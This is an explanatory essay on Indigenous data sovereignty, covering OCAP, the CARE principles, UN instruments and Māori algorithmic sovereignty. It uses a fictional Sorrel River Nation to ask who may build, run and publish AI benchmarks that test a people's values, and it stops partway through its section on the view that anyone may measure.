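# Indigenous data sovereignty and the testing of AI models against a community's values

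## What Indigenous data sovereignty and AI value benchmarks are

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous Peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about themselves. Demographers, health researchers and Indigenous leaders developed the idea with censuses, surveys and biological samples in mind. Its best-known statement is the CARE principles (Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility, Ethics), which an international network of Indigenous researchers and their allies released in 2019. An AI value benchmark is a test that scores how closely an AI model's answers match the values of a group of people. AI researchers developed benchmarks to compare their models. Indigenous data sovereignty becomes relevant when a benchmark tests for the values of an Indigenous People, because someone has to record those values and score the model's answers against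 that record.

### What counts as Indigenous data

*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020), the first formal publication of the principles, defines Indigenous data as including information about a people's lands, skies and resources, about its individual members (such as health, census and commercial records), and about the people as a collective, such as oral histories, clan knowledge and cultural sites. The information counts regardless of who produced it or who holds it now, so the term covers a member's file in a government hospital as well as a clan's origin story. Non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data, which is a large part of why Indigenous peoples' claim to govern it causes friction.

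*Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) uses a still wider definition, which covers any data that "impact" Indigenous Peoples, nations and communities. Read literally, that would include a mining company's share price, so the narrower sense (information about a people, its members, lands, language or knowledge) is easier to work with. The paper also distinguishes Indigenous data sovereignty, which is the right itself, from Indigenous data governance, which is the rules and bodies a people uses to exercise that right.

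### From OCAP to CARE

In Canada, the claim grew out of a gap in official statistics. In 1994 the federal government left First Nations people living on reserves out of three major national population surveys, as the First Nations Information Governance Centre recounts in *Our History*. First Nations are one of Canada's three broad Indigenous groups, with Inuit and Métis. Advocates and academics came together over the missing data, and in 1996 the Assembly of First Nations formed a steering committee to design its own national health survey. In 1998 that committee established the principles of OCAP, at first called "OCA" for ownership, control and access. The members soon added a P for possession.

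The First Nations Information Governance Centre explains the four terms in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from planning to managing the results. Access is a community's right to obtain data about itself, wherever they are held, and to decide who else may obtain them. Possession is physical control of the data, which the Centre treats as the means of enforcing ownership. A community that keeps the files on its own server does not have to ask anyone for them.

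The principles grew out of a long record of bad experience with researchers. First Nations people complained of being "researched to death" by outsiders who did not return their results and whose work did not benefit the communities. The Centre cites a 1970s study of alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska, the "Bad Blood" research on the Nuu-chah-nulth First Nation in the 1980s, and a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe of Arizona. The Centre also says that Western law has no concept of a community's rights in information, only an individual's, and that OCAP was meant to fill that gap.

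OCAP belongs to First Nations alone, and the Centre insists that the principles do not represent Indigenous Peoples in general. Each First Nation may also interpret them in its own way. After finding that academics and others were misrepresenting OCAP, the Centre registered the logo as a trademark in 2014 and the acronym in 2015. It had already been applying OCAP since 2010 through a certification process for research projects, surveys and information systems, according to Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor in *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples* (2016).

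Kukutai and Taylor's chapter opens the volume that turned these separate efforts into a field. The volume came out of a July 2015 workshop in Canberra of scholars, Indigenous representatives and officials from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. At the time, national governments and technology companies used "data sovereignty" to mean that data are subject to the laws of the country that stores them. The charter of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, which the chapter reprints, instead defines it to mean that data are subject to the laws of the nation from which they were collected.

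Much of the volume is about who decides what the numbers describe. Maggie Walter, one of its contributors, searched Google for "indigenous statistics" and found results overwhelmingly about what she calls the five Ds: disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference. Together, such statistics can portray a "problematic people" even if every figure is correct. Another contributor, Matthew Snipp, set three conditions for correcting this. Indigenous Peoples must have the power to determine who counts as a member, the data must reflect their priorities, and they must control what others collect about them and who can see it. The editors acknowledged that the book concentrates on research, policy and planning, and leaves legal, commercial and technological questions for later.

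By then, funders and journals increasingly wanted scientists to share their data, but many Indigenous Peoples had reason to fear what strangers would do with data they no longer controlled. In November 2018, Indigenous and allied researchers met in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft principles that could work worldwide. They compared existing frameworks, including OCAP, and concluded that the mainstream ones dealt well enough with the data themselves. The Indigenous frameworks also considered people and purpose, and the drafters based the CARE principles on that. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network of Indigenous data sovereignty groups, released the principles in September 2019.

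### The four principles and their twelve parts

*Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) gives the full wording of the four principles, each of which has three sub-principles. Collective Benefit requires people to design systems for collecting or sharing data so that Indigenous Peoples gain from them. Authority to Control recognises Indigenous Peoples' rights in the data, including the power to determine how data represent and identify them. Responsibility obliges people who work with Indigenous data to show, with openly available evidence, how their use of the data supports self-determination and collective benefit. Ethics makes the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous Peoples the main concern at every stage, from collection to reuse.

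| Sub-principle | What someone who holds the data must do |
|---|---|
| **Collective Benefit** | |
| C1. Inclusive development and innovation | Help Indigenous nations and communities use and reuse the data for their own development. |
| C2. Improved governance and citizen engagement | Use the data to plan and evaluate services that communities need, and give communities a clearer view of outside policies that affect them. |
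| C3. Equitable outcomes | Share fairly with the community any value that comes from its data. |
| **Authority to Control** | |
| A1. Recognising rights and interests | Obtain free, prior and informed consent, from the people as well as from individuals, before collecting or using the data. |
| A2. Data for governance | Give the people access to data that they need in order to govern themselves. |
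| A3. Governance of data | Follow the people's own protocols and let them lead on stewardship and access. |
| **Responsibility** | |
| R1. Positive relationships | Build relations of respect and trust, as the people define them, and uphold their dignity in creating, interpreting and using the data. |
| R2. Expanding capability and capacity | Support data skills, a data workforce and digital infrastructure in the community. |
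| R3. Indigenous languages and worldviews | Provide resources for data grounded in the people's languages, worldviews and lived experience. |
| **Ethics** | |
| E1. Minimising harm and maximising benefit | Avoid portraying the people in terms of deficit, and assess harms and benefits from their point of view. |
| E2. Justice | Address imbalances of power and resources, and include representatives of the community. |
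| E3. Future use | Consider later uses and harms, and record the data's origin, purpose and limits, including any conditions of consent. |

Some of these principles bear directly on a test of values. The full wording of R3 counts "values and principles" as part of lived experience, so CARE clearly covers a record of what a people holds right or wrong. C3 and R2 together require the data holder to act as well as to avoid harm, so a team that only obtained consent and kept the data safe would still have failed to meet them.

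The wording is general, though, and does not specify how large a fair share of the benefit is or whose signature counts as consent. Carroll and colleagues look to the research codes of Native nations in the United States for detail. The Cherokee Nation, for example, will support only research that brings the tribe's ideas into the study and addresses Cherokee needs. Under another code, research cannot begin until every community and individual it could affect has approved it after full disclosure.

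No one can sue over a breach of the CARE principles alone. Hudson, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data*, acknowledge that such principles "are not legally enforceable". They suggest that enforcement could come from spelling out specific rights, which tribal codes or national laws could then adopt. UNESCO's recommendation on open science and Australia's code of ethics for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research now include CARE, so a researcher may well encounter it as a condition set by another body.

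### How CARE differs from FAIR

CARE was named as a companion to FAIR, a set of principles for scientific data published in 2016. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under these principles, other researchers and their software should be able to find a dataset, learn how to obtain it, combine it with other datasets and understand it well enough to reuse it. This mostly requires good labels and standard formats.

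A people can restrict access to its data and still follow FAIR, provided the data are clearly described and the description includes the terms of access. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, in its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, criticises FAIR for making sharing easier while "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". Such rules favour whoever already has the data and the means to exploit them.

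A researcher can usually check alone whether a dataset is FAIR, but has to talk to people to satisfy CARE. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2021 that no process yet existed for assessing whether a project had met the CARE principles. Their examples show that a dataset can meet one set of principles without meeting the other. Tribal databases often follow the people's own protocols, in keeping with CARE, but lack the rich description that FAIR requires. New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure, which links government records about individuals, has an access protocol built on Māori concepts and intended to meet both. Many scientific datasets are moving towards FAIR with no steps towards CARE, and the same could easily be true of a well-documented value benchmark on a public website. Anyone could find, download and run it, but that would not show whether the people whose values it records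 had agreed to its existence.

### The UN Declaration and consent

CARE rests on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Kukutai and Taylor list thirteen articles with a bearing on how states describe Indigenous Peoples in statistics: 3, 4, 5, 15(1), 18, 19, 20(1), 23, 31, 32, 33, 38 and 42. They single out four as having direct implications for collecting such information:

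- Article 18 is the right to take part in decisions that affect a people's rights, through representatives it has chosen itself.
- Article 19 obliges states to consult a people's own institutions, in order to obtain its free, prior and informed consent, before adopting laws or measures that may affect it.
- Article 23 is the right to set priorities and strategies for development.
- Article 31 is the right to maintain, control, protect and develop cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and the intellectual property in them.

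Carroll and colleagues put the most weight on Article 31. None of the four articles mentions data, so it is an interpretation to extend control over traditional knowledge to a spreadsheet about it. That interpretation is natural if the spreadsheet records the knowledge itself, but more of a stretch if it records, say, household incomes. Article 19 also addresses states, whereas a company or university is more likely to build a benchmark. CARE addresses this gap by placing duties on anyone who works with Indigenous data, but it lacks the authority of the Declaration's text.

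Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that a people gives through its own institutions, without pressure, before an action begins and with knowledge of its effects. Unlike the consent a patient or survey respondent gives by signing a form, it comes from the people as a whole. CARE requires both collective and individual consent. Hudson and colleagues add that a people may consent to only part of a project and may withdraw later, and that whoever seeks consent must fully disclose present and future risks to the people. Future risks are hard to disclose when collecting data, because the collector seldom knows every way others will use it.

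The interpretation has gained some official backing. In August 2025 the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples published *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*, a study for the Human Rights Council. The month before, Indigenous Peoples Rights International had welcomed the project in its *EMRIP Statement* (2025), citing the role of data in self-determination and the importance of free, prior and informed consent to data collection.

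### The 2025 communiqué

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), addressed to everyone who uses the principles, the Alliance describes them as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data. Where a people has its own standards, those come first, and the Alliance lists dozens of local resources, from the Karuk Tribe's policy on collaborative research to the Sámi Ownership and Data Access principles. A community with no such rules can use CARE to tell outsiders what it expects of them. Local rules take priority for the sake of accountability, because a data holder who follows them answers to particular people who can object.

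The Alliance also wants CARE applied to existing data as well as new projects. In 2020, Carroll and colleagues still listed existing databases among the subjects for further research.

Both points affect a team planning a value benchmark. There is no general Indigenous standard that the team could meet once for all peoples, so for questions about Sámi values it would need to follow Sámi rules. If it took its reference answers from an old survey or interview archive, it would still have to follow the relevant people's rules, even though somebody else collected the answers decades ago.

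### The five parts of a value benchmark

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) describes a typical benchmark as two sets of data, the prompts given to a model and the answers the test's makers expect. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and also as targets, so a popular benchmark changes the models it measures. If developers adopted a benchmark of a people's values, it could shape what millions of users read when they ask about that people.

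Most benchmarks have an answer key that does not depend on whom one asks, though the key can still be wrong. Aspen Digital cites researchers who found wrong or unsupportable answers to about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level knowledge. A chemist can correct a chemistry answer by doing more chemistry, but the only way to check a claim about a people's values is to ask the people themselves.

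A value benchmark has five parts: questions, reference answers, a scoring rule, the scores, and the claim someone makes based on the scores. For example, suppose a university team builds a benchmark for the Sorrel River Nation, a fictional people of 4,000 with an elected council.

One of its **questions** concerns a museum that holds an old recording of an elder telling a story that families of the Nation tell only in winter. May the museum put the recording online? The options are (A) yes; (B) only if the elder's family agrees; (C) only if the Nation's council agrees; and (D) no. The team needed some knowledge of the Nation to write this question, since an outsider would not know that the story is told only in winter.

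To get the **reference answers**, the team asks 200 adult members the question. Their replies are spread across all four options, and the team records the full distribution as the Nation's answer. If the team had asked only elders, or only members living in the city, the distribution might have been quite different, and the same question would then have tested models against a different answer.

The **scoring rule** turns a comparison into a number. Here the team asks the model the question 100 times and counts how often it picks each option. For each of the four options, the team takes the smaller of the members' percentage and the model's, then adds up the results. A perfect match would give 100.

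| Option | Members | Model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes | 10% | 40% | 10 |
| B. If the family agrees | 25% | 30% | 25 |
| C. If the council agrees | 45% | 20% | 20 |
| D. No | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| **Score** | | | **65** |

Another formula can give a different score. Under a rule that compared only the most popular option, this model would score zero, because its most common choice is A and the members' is C.

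The **scores** are the resulting numbers: 65 on this question and, say, an average of 81 over the benchmark's 200 questions. An average can hide poor results in some areas. Aspen Digital gives the example of AI models for diagnosing skin disease, which scored highly on a standard dataset, but researchers who separated the results by skin tone found that the models did significantly worse on darker skin. The model in the Sorrel River case might likewise do very well on questions about hospitality and badly on questions about sacred stories.

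The **claim** comes last. The team might report that one version of the model scored 81 on 200 questions in English, measured against the replies of 200 members. The company that built the model might announce that it is "aligned with Sorrel River values". Both statements draw on the same scores, but the company's suggests that the model will respect the Nation's values in situations nobody tested, and many readers will assume that the Nation agrees. That assumption would become stronger if the company put the statement on a certificate, a public assurance that the model met a stated standard.

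CARE fits some of these parts more easily than others. The reference answers are information about the Nation that came from its members, so they are Indigenous data under any of the definitions above. The question about the winter story contains some of the Nation's knowledge, but a question about returning a lost wallet might contain none. The scoring rule is arithmetic and could be used for any group, although somebody has to decide whether a minority view within the Nation should count. The scores describe the behaviour of the company's model, but nobody could calculate them without the members' replies. The claim is about both the model and the Nation. Some Māori scholars already extend the argument from data to the systems that use them, which they call Māori algorithmic sovereignty, and a researcher who thinks that anyone may test a public model will resist that extension. The dispute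 is over which of the five parts, if any, should be under the authority of the people whose values the benchmark is supposed to measure.

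## The view that only the people concerned may authorise or refuse a test of its values

On the most demanding view, all five parts of a value benchmark belong under the authority of the people whose values it covers. Nobody could build a test of Sorrel River values, run it or announce a result without the Nation's agreement, and the Nation could refuse without giving reasons. The scholars and advocates who support this view mostly wrote about data and algorithms in general, so a defender has to assemble the argument for benchmarks from their work. It runs in four steps:

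1. Answers about a people's values are data about that people.
2. An algorithm is a use of data, so authority over the data extends to the algorithms that use them.
3. A benchmark is an algorithm of an unusually powerful kind, because it decides what counts as a correct account of the people.
4. Authority over the data therefore includes authority over the test, and with it the power to refuse one.

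### Answers about values as data about a people

The university team might reply that it only collected opinions from 200 members, each of whom was free to speak for herself. Defenders of the view can accept this, because they object to the team adding up the replies and publishing the result as the Nation's answer. Companies would care about the benchmark because it carries the Nation's name rather than the label "200 adults who answered an email", and the Nation has a claim over what people do under its name.

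The team could also ask no one and take its reference answers from old ethnographies, or have another AI model write them. Then no member would have contributed anything she could withhold. The argument still applies, because the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in its 2025 study, defined Indigenous data as information that is "about, from or may affect" Indigenous Peoples. Such answers are still about the Nation, even if they are wrong. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in *EMRIP19* (2026), a joint statement to the Mechanism, gave a reason to worry more about such material, which outsiders often created and which can be incomplete, biased or "rooted in colonial perspectives".

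The phrase "may affect" is very broad, and the Mechanism's experts recognised this problem. They distinguished between data explicitly about Indigenous Peoples, data that include them through statistical breakdowns, and data that affect them only indirectly, and they warned against applying the same rights to every type.

### An algorithm as a use of data

Researchers and government agencies in New Zealand were already using principles of Māori data sovereignty to guide how they handled Māori data. In *Māori algorithmic sovereignty*, Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2023) explicitly extended these principles to algorithms, which they treated as one use of data. In their view, an algorithm would come under Māori laws and governance if it uses Māori data, or if someone applies it to Māori people or to environments in which Māori have rights and interests.

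Their definition of "algorithm" includes a system's code, the motives of the people who commission it, its design, its inputs and outputs, and the decisions people make with the results. It also includes funding, maintaining, monitoring and testing the system over its life.

A value benchmark fits this picture in two ways. It can be part of testing somebody else's system, and it also looks like an algorithmic system itself. *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), a short statement by Tikanga in Technology, the research team behind the idea, defines such a system as one that uses computation to turn inputs into outputs for making or supporting decisions. In the Sorrel River test, the inputs are the members' replies and the model's answers, the output is a score, and a company might use the score to decide whether to release the model.

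The statement has six principles, each with three sub-principles. The table applies one sub-principle from each to a benchmark of Māori values, a use that Brown and colleagues do not discuss.

| Principle | Sub-principle | What it would mean for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga (authority) | Control: Māori have the right to control an algorithm's motives, design, inputs and interpretation. | Māori would decide why the test exists, what it asks and what a score means. |
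| Whakapapa (relationships) | Transparency: it should be clear, before anyone applies the algorithm, who is involved and why. | The team would name its funders and the source of its reference answers before testing any model. |
| Whanaungatanga (obligations) | Redress: Māori have the right to challenge an output or outcome. | A community could contest a reference answer or a score. |
| Kotahitanga (collective benefit) | Benefit: the design must let Māori gain, individually and collectively. | The test would have to do something for Māori as well as for the developer. |
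| Manaakitanga (reciprocity) | Consent: a community must agree to both the development and the use of the system. | The team would need agreement to build the test, and agreement to run it. |
| Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) | Restrictions: Māori decide which inputs and outputs are tapu (restricted) or noa (open). | Māori would decide whether anyone may publish the questions, answers and scores. |

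The consent sub-principle requires more than a single signature at the start. A community that agreed to help a university build a test would not thereby have agreed to let a company use it in a product launch two years later. Consent must also be free, prior and informed, and it covers the data, the outputs and any elements of the system that Māori control. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus said that ticking a box under terms many people have not read or understood is not consent, and that decisions about collective knowledge belong to a people's own customary laws and decision-making.

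Brown and colleagues added redress when they adapted the data principles to algorithms. The addition makes sense because algorithms, unlike stored data, produce results that people act on. Developers must set up a way to challenge those results while they are building the system. For a benchmark, that would mean having a procedure for correcting bad reference answers in place before the first score appears.

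The sub-principle on restrictions makes the strongest claim. Most researchers would accept that a people may keep a sacred story out of a public dataset. Under this sub-principle, Māori would also decide whether outputs are open, including a benchmark score that describes a company's model.

The Māori argument has a legal basis that many other peoples would lack. Article 2 of Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, recognises the chiefs' continuing control over their taonga, or treasured possessions. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims of treaty breaches, has recognised that all data have the potential to be taonga, though whether a particular dataset qualifies is open to argument. The duty to protect taonga also falls on the Crown, so an American AI company could argue that the treaty does not bind it because it never signed it.

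The principles also fit government algorithms better than chatbots. Brown and colleagues start from algorithms that government agencies run when they discuss how to use the principles. They criticise New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, for example, because it commits agencies to embedding a Māori perspective but gives Māori no right to take an active part. A welfare agency that scores Māori families has clearly applied an algorithm to them, and it knows whom to ask for consent. It is less clear that anyone has applied a chatbot to a community when a member opens one on her phone.

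### The power to define a correct account

A value benchmark describes a people as a whole, whereas most algorithms that affect a people sort its members one at a time. The team that builds the benchmark chooses the questions and answer options, decides which members to ask, and then treats the results as the correct answers when it scores a model.

The Vietnamese government denies that the Khmer Krom of the Mekong Delta are an Indigenous people. In July 2026 the Khmer Krom's federation told a UN panel on AI that models trained on official records risk presenting this denial as objective fact and leaving out the name of their homeland, Kampuchea Krom, according to the UN transcript. A benchmark could make this worse if its reference answers came from the same records. A model that called the Khmer Krom Indigenous would then lose points, and a developer who wanted a better score would train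 that answer out of it.

Less political choices can also distort the record. The four options for the question about the winter story don't include "it depends on the season" or "that is not for me to say". A member who would give either answer has to pick something else, so the published percentages misreport her view. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples described the same fault in official statistics, which often impose outside categories that conflict with how Indigenous Peoples identify themselves.

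A critic could answer that every book about a people also offers an account of it, and that nobody needs permission to write one. But readers can compare a bad book with a better one, whereas a popular benchmark changes the models that people consult. The third step therefore holds only if the benchmark is used enough to affect those models, since one that three researchers run once and forget has little or no power over the Nation.

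### The power to refuse

If a people has the authority to decide who uses its data, it must be able to refuse, since a consent procedure that can only end in yes is a formality. Few would dispute that members may decline to answer the team's questions, or that their council may advise them to decline. The view also holds that the Nation may forbid a test that the team builds entirely from published books and runs on a public model, without contacting anyone in the Nation. A researcher could accept the first three steps and still object to this one.

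Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaiʻi at McGill University, asked the July panel, "Do we or anyone else on the planet have a right to refusal?" She was speaking about AI and Indigenous knowledge in general, and did not answer the question.

### The Expert Mechanism's study and the July 2026 panel

The Expert Mechanism advises the UN Human Rights Council, and governments and companies can ignore its advice, but a people negotiating with an AI company would find useful support in its 2025 study. The experts wrote that Indigenous sovereignty "must also extend to" data and the systems people build from it, including algorithmic models and AI. This matches the second step of the argument almost word for word. The support is only partly independent, because the same paragraph cites Māori data sovereignty as its example.

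The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples held that anyone collecting data about Indigenous Peoples should respect free, prior and informed consent "at all levels". The experts welcomed AI as a way to preserve languages and oral histories, provided that Indigenous Peoples consent to such projects and govern them. They also warned that digitising traditional knowledge or the details of sacred sites can let companies and other outsiders misuse the knowledge or desecrate the sites.

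The study ends with a list of recommendations, Advice No. 18. Several of them address companies as well as states:

- They should recognise Indigenous Peoples' sovereignty over data "about them or collected from them".
- They should give effect to Indigenous data governance, including where generative AI uses the data.
- They should adhere to free, prior and informed consent in their work on AI with Indigenous Peoples.

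The Mechanism also asked states and international organisations to hold AI producers and users accountable when they violate intellectual property rights. Neither the study nor the advice mentions testing a model's values. The nearest recommendation is that states should ensure Indigenous participation in producing and analysing information, including for AI systems, to avoid bias, but participation is much weaker than the power to stop an analysis.

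The Mechanism took up the subject again in a panel on AI at its Geneva session on 14 July 2026. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway asked it for studies and recommendations on carrying out the UN Declaration in the age of AI. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus asked for specific guidance on AI that is written in partnership with Indigenous Peoples and respects their data sovereignty. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact repeated the request that week in its *EMRIP19 Agenda Item 11* (2026), under the agenda item on the Mechanism's future work. A fellow from Palau wanted guidance on consent to digitising the genetic material of marine life. A legal scholar from Russia proposed an international document on AI and Indigenous rights, and a complaints mechanism.

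One organisation, Action for Human Rights, proposed something close to the power that this view requires. Its Indigenous data sovereignty council would be established by law and could veto public-sector AI projects and enforce free, prior and informed consent. The veto would presumably cover a benchmark commissioned by a government agency, but it might not cover one from a private university. Among governments, Canada went furthest towards the second step, affirming that Indigenous data sovereignty "must extend to data, algorithms, and systems".

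Australia's representative said that her country would establish an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI systems. Anne Dennis, of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council, replied that her organisation had looked for Indigenous researchers or Indigenous-focused projects at the institute and could not identify any. If this work exists, she said, it should be visible. Her complaint about Indigenous people being left out of testing does not imply that the testing should stop.

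Most speakers had other priorities. The Implementation Project, which supports Native nations in the United States at the UN, listed the main concerns as exclusion from AI development, lack of consent, and the effect of data centres on Indigenous lands and waters. The panel is good evidence that many Indigenous organisations want authority over AI that uses their knowledge, but nobody asked them whether they want authority over every test of an AI model. The Mechanism was to report on the session to the Human Rights Council that autumn.

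### Refusing to be scored at all

On a stronger form of the view, a value benchmark would be a mistake even if the Nation's own council commissioned it, because values exist in relations with kin and land and lose their meaning when turned into separate questions.

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) supplies much of the material. It came out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi, attended mostly by Indigenous people who work with both their cultures and digital technology. The participants wrote that many Indigenous ways of knowing do not put human beings at the centre, and that kinship can extend to animals, plants, wind and rock. In the paper, "protocol" means guidelines for starting and keeping up a relationship with people or non-human kin. On this account, developers are building a relationship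 that they then have to look after, even if they believe they are building a tool.

On this view, a member's answer to the question about the winter story might depend on whether the elder was her grandmother, who is asking, and what her family owes to the place where the story happened. Someone with other ties could rightly answer differently. If the community leaves such a decision to one family, everyone else's opinions do not measure the right answer. A model that matched the members' replies perfectly would score 100, but it would tell the museum to publish one time in ten.

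The working group also insisted that no single Indigenous perspective exists. Its members declined to speak even for their own communities, and wrote that scholars who homogenised Indigenous practices had done a kind of violence to Indigenous thought. A table of percentages shows that people disagree, but it leaves out each person's reasons and standing, which on this view are the important part.

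Arista told the July panel that for most of her people "knowledge is not data", and that it is neither property nor something one can give away. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, similarly describes information as a living taonga with mauri (life force), whakapapa (ancestry) and tapu, which people should look after rather than own. This makes the two forms of the view hard to combine, because the four-step argument begins with the claim that answers about values are data, and Arista's remark seems to deny it. One could reconcile them by saying that knowledge becomes data only when somebody records it, and that the record then comes under the people's authority. But people who hold the stronger form would prefer that nobody made the record.

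Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang defended refusal as a general position in their 2014 essay *R-Words: Refusing Research*. They argued that universities are eager for stories of pain from colonised communities, that the academy does not deserve some forms of knowledge, and that research may not be the intervention a community needs. Refusal in their sense can also turn attention back on the institutions that want to do the research. If the Sorrel River Nation followed their reasoning, it might turn down the benchmark and ask instead for an inquiry into the company, starting with where the company got the old recordings in its training data.

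The working group's members thought it "imperative" to engage with AI early and vigorously, because outsiders had so often used new technologies against Indigenous people. They offered their paper as a starting point for conversations and said it was no substitute for relationships with particular communities. A defender of total refusal can draw on their account of relationships, but would need to add arguments that they did not make.

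Indigenous organisations also run their own surveys when they find them useful. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples praised a 1984 survey by the Māori Women's Welfare League, which used Māori methods to ask over 1,000 women about health, culture and family. Inuit organisations run every part of their own national health survey. A defender of this view could say that these surveys serve the people's own planning, whereas a benchmark grades a machine. That reply is fair for stories and ceremonies, but weaker for values that a people already writes down for outsiders. For example, a nation that writes "ask us before you begin" in its research code has stated one of its values in a form that anyone can check.

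### The harm that nobody measures

The main objection to refusing a test is that the people's members will go on using the model anyway. A speaker from Aceh, in Sumatra, told the July panel that many young people there make videos with AI. An association of people from the Chittagong Hill Tracts in Bangladesh said that AI tools already help it translate information and deal with institutions. If a model gives false or insulting answers about their people, these users will receive them whether or not anyone has measured how often this happens.

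The panel supplied an example of such an error. The president of a heritage organisation told it that search engines and AI systems cannot find her people, call them Mongolian, or treat them as a branch of the Hmong. She spelled out their name, M-O-N-G, but the United Nations transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, prints "Hmong" before and after the spelled-out letters.

Some advocates of data sovereignty also support the objection. The Expert Mechanism warns in its study that without separate figures, Indigenous Peoples struggle to measure changes in their communities or show governments what they need. Norway does not break its statistics down by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse, and so has no general basis for statistics about the Sámi. Refusing tests of AI models could cause a similar problem. Developers tend to fix the failures they can measure, so if some peoples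 permit tests and others refuse, the models may improve for the first group and stay bad for the second.

One reply is that the view forbids only tests the people have not authorised, so they can run their own and keep the results private. First Nations in Canada did something similar in the 1990s, when they designed their own surveys in response to a gap in the federal ones. Brown and colleagues also begin with measurement. They would first quantify whether a suspect algorithm produces biased outcomes for Māori, and on what scale. They would then use the Māori principles to find the source of the bias, and measure again after the repair. Somebody who holds the ordinary form of the view can therefore accept nearly everything in the objection and still insist that the people decide who does the testing.

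Doing its own testing works well for a people with the necessary staff and money. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has built its own AI tools. Storslett said that the Sámi AI Lab had also developed vital tools, though with limited funding. A nation of 4,000 may have no engineers at all, and the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus pointed out that many communities across Asia lack reliable internet. If these peoples decide to do the testing themselves, years could pass before any test happens.

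A second reply is that finding harm seldom requires a score for values. Asking a model for a people's name is enough to show whether it gets the name wrong. A developer could learn what to fix from a log of members' complaints or a short list of factual errors, without any claim about what the people believes. The Chittagong association already recommends a check of this kind, comparing AI translations with the originals. I think this is the best answer available to the stronger form of the view, but it does not cover everything.

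Some harms depend on what a people thinks is right. For example, a model might advise a museum to publish a recording that a family would want kept private. A tester cannot recognise that advice as harmful without knowing something about that people's values.

Defenders can also question whether a test would reduce the harm. A tester must know the restricted stories to check whether a model reveals them, so the test creates another copy that could leak. A good score might also make a harmful product easier to sell. If the real wrong is that a company released a model that uses the Nation's knowledge without asking, the remedy is consent and redress for the release, and a benchmark would only measure how well the company had done without them. This argument is persuasive when a health service is choosing a diagnostic tool, because the service can wait for an agreement. It is less persuasive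 for a chatbot that members have already chosen to use, because the Nation's refusal of a test gives the company no reason to withdraw the chatbot.

A refusal then mainly disadvantages those members, who may never have had a say in the decision. A sub-principle of the Māori principles addresses this conflict by requiring a balance between the rights, risks and benefits of individuals and those of the collectives they belong to, but it does not specify how to strike that balance. A council that turned down a test of a model its teenagers use every day would at least owe them another way to report what the model gets wrong.

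## The view that anyone may measure and publish

Suppose a graduate student with no tie to the Sorrel River Nation collects published interviews with its members, writes a test from them, runs it on a public model and posts the score. The open view holds that she needed nobody's permission. Under this view, the Nation may criticise her test, publish a better one or advise its members not to help her, but it has no right to stop her. Researchers who build value benchmarks commonly act on this view without arguing for it, by taking questions and answers from public sources and releasing the results. Explicit arguments for it come mainly from research ethics, where scholars have long disagreed about whether a group should be able to block a study of itself.

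People who hold this view can still accept that nobody may steal an archive, break a promise to an elder or publish a sacred story, because those acts would be wrong even if no benchmark came of them. They deny only that an Indigenous people has a further right to control the measurement itself.

### The case for open measurement

Outsiders can check a score only if they can calculate it themselves. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, released OpinionQA, a test made from 1,498 American survey questions, with all its code and data. An independent researcher, Jo (2026), then used it for a new experiment in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* without having to ask anyone. Jo counted 1,506 questions, eight more than the original paper. The difference probably doesn't matter, but anyone can look for the extra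 eight in the released files. If a council or a company kept the questions to itself, outsiders would have to trust the scores it reported.

Open measurement also prevents an authority from suppressing a finding it dislikes. A test of Sorrel River values might show that members disagree with their council about a mine, and a council with a veto would then have a conflict of interest. Canada's national research ethics policy, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, normally requires researchers to engage a community's leaders, but it recognizes that research that critically examines Indigenous governments or people in authority can be ethical without that step. The policy's example is Sisters in Spirit, a project that the Native Women's Association of Canada launched in 2005. It interviewed the families of missing and murdered women and examined whether public institutions, including Indigenous ones, had protected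 the women. This exception is narrower than the open view because it covers only scrutiny of the powerful, and researchers who use it must still respect cultural norms and keep participants safe.

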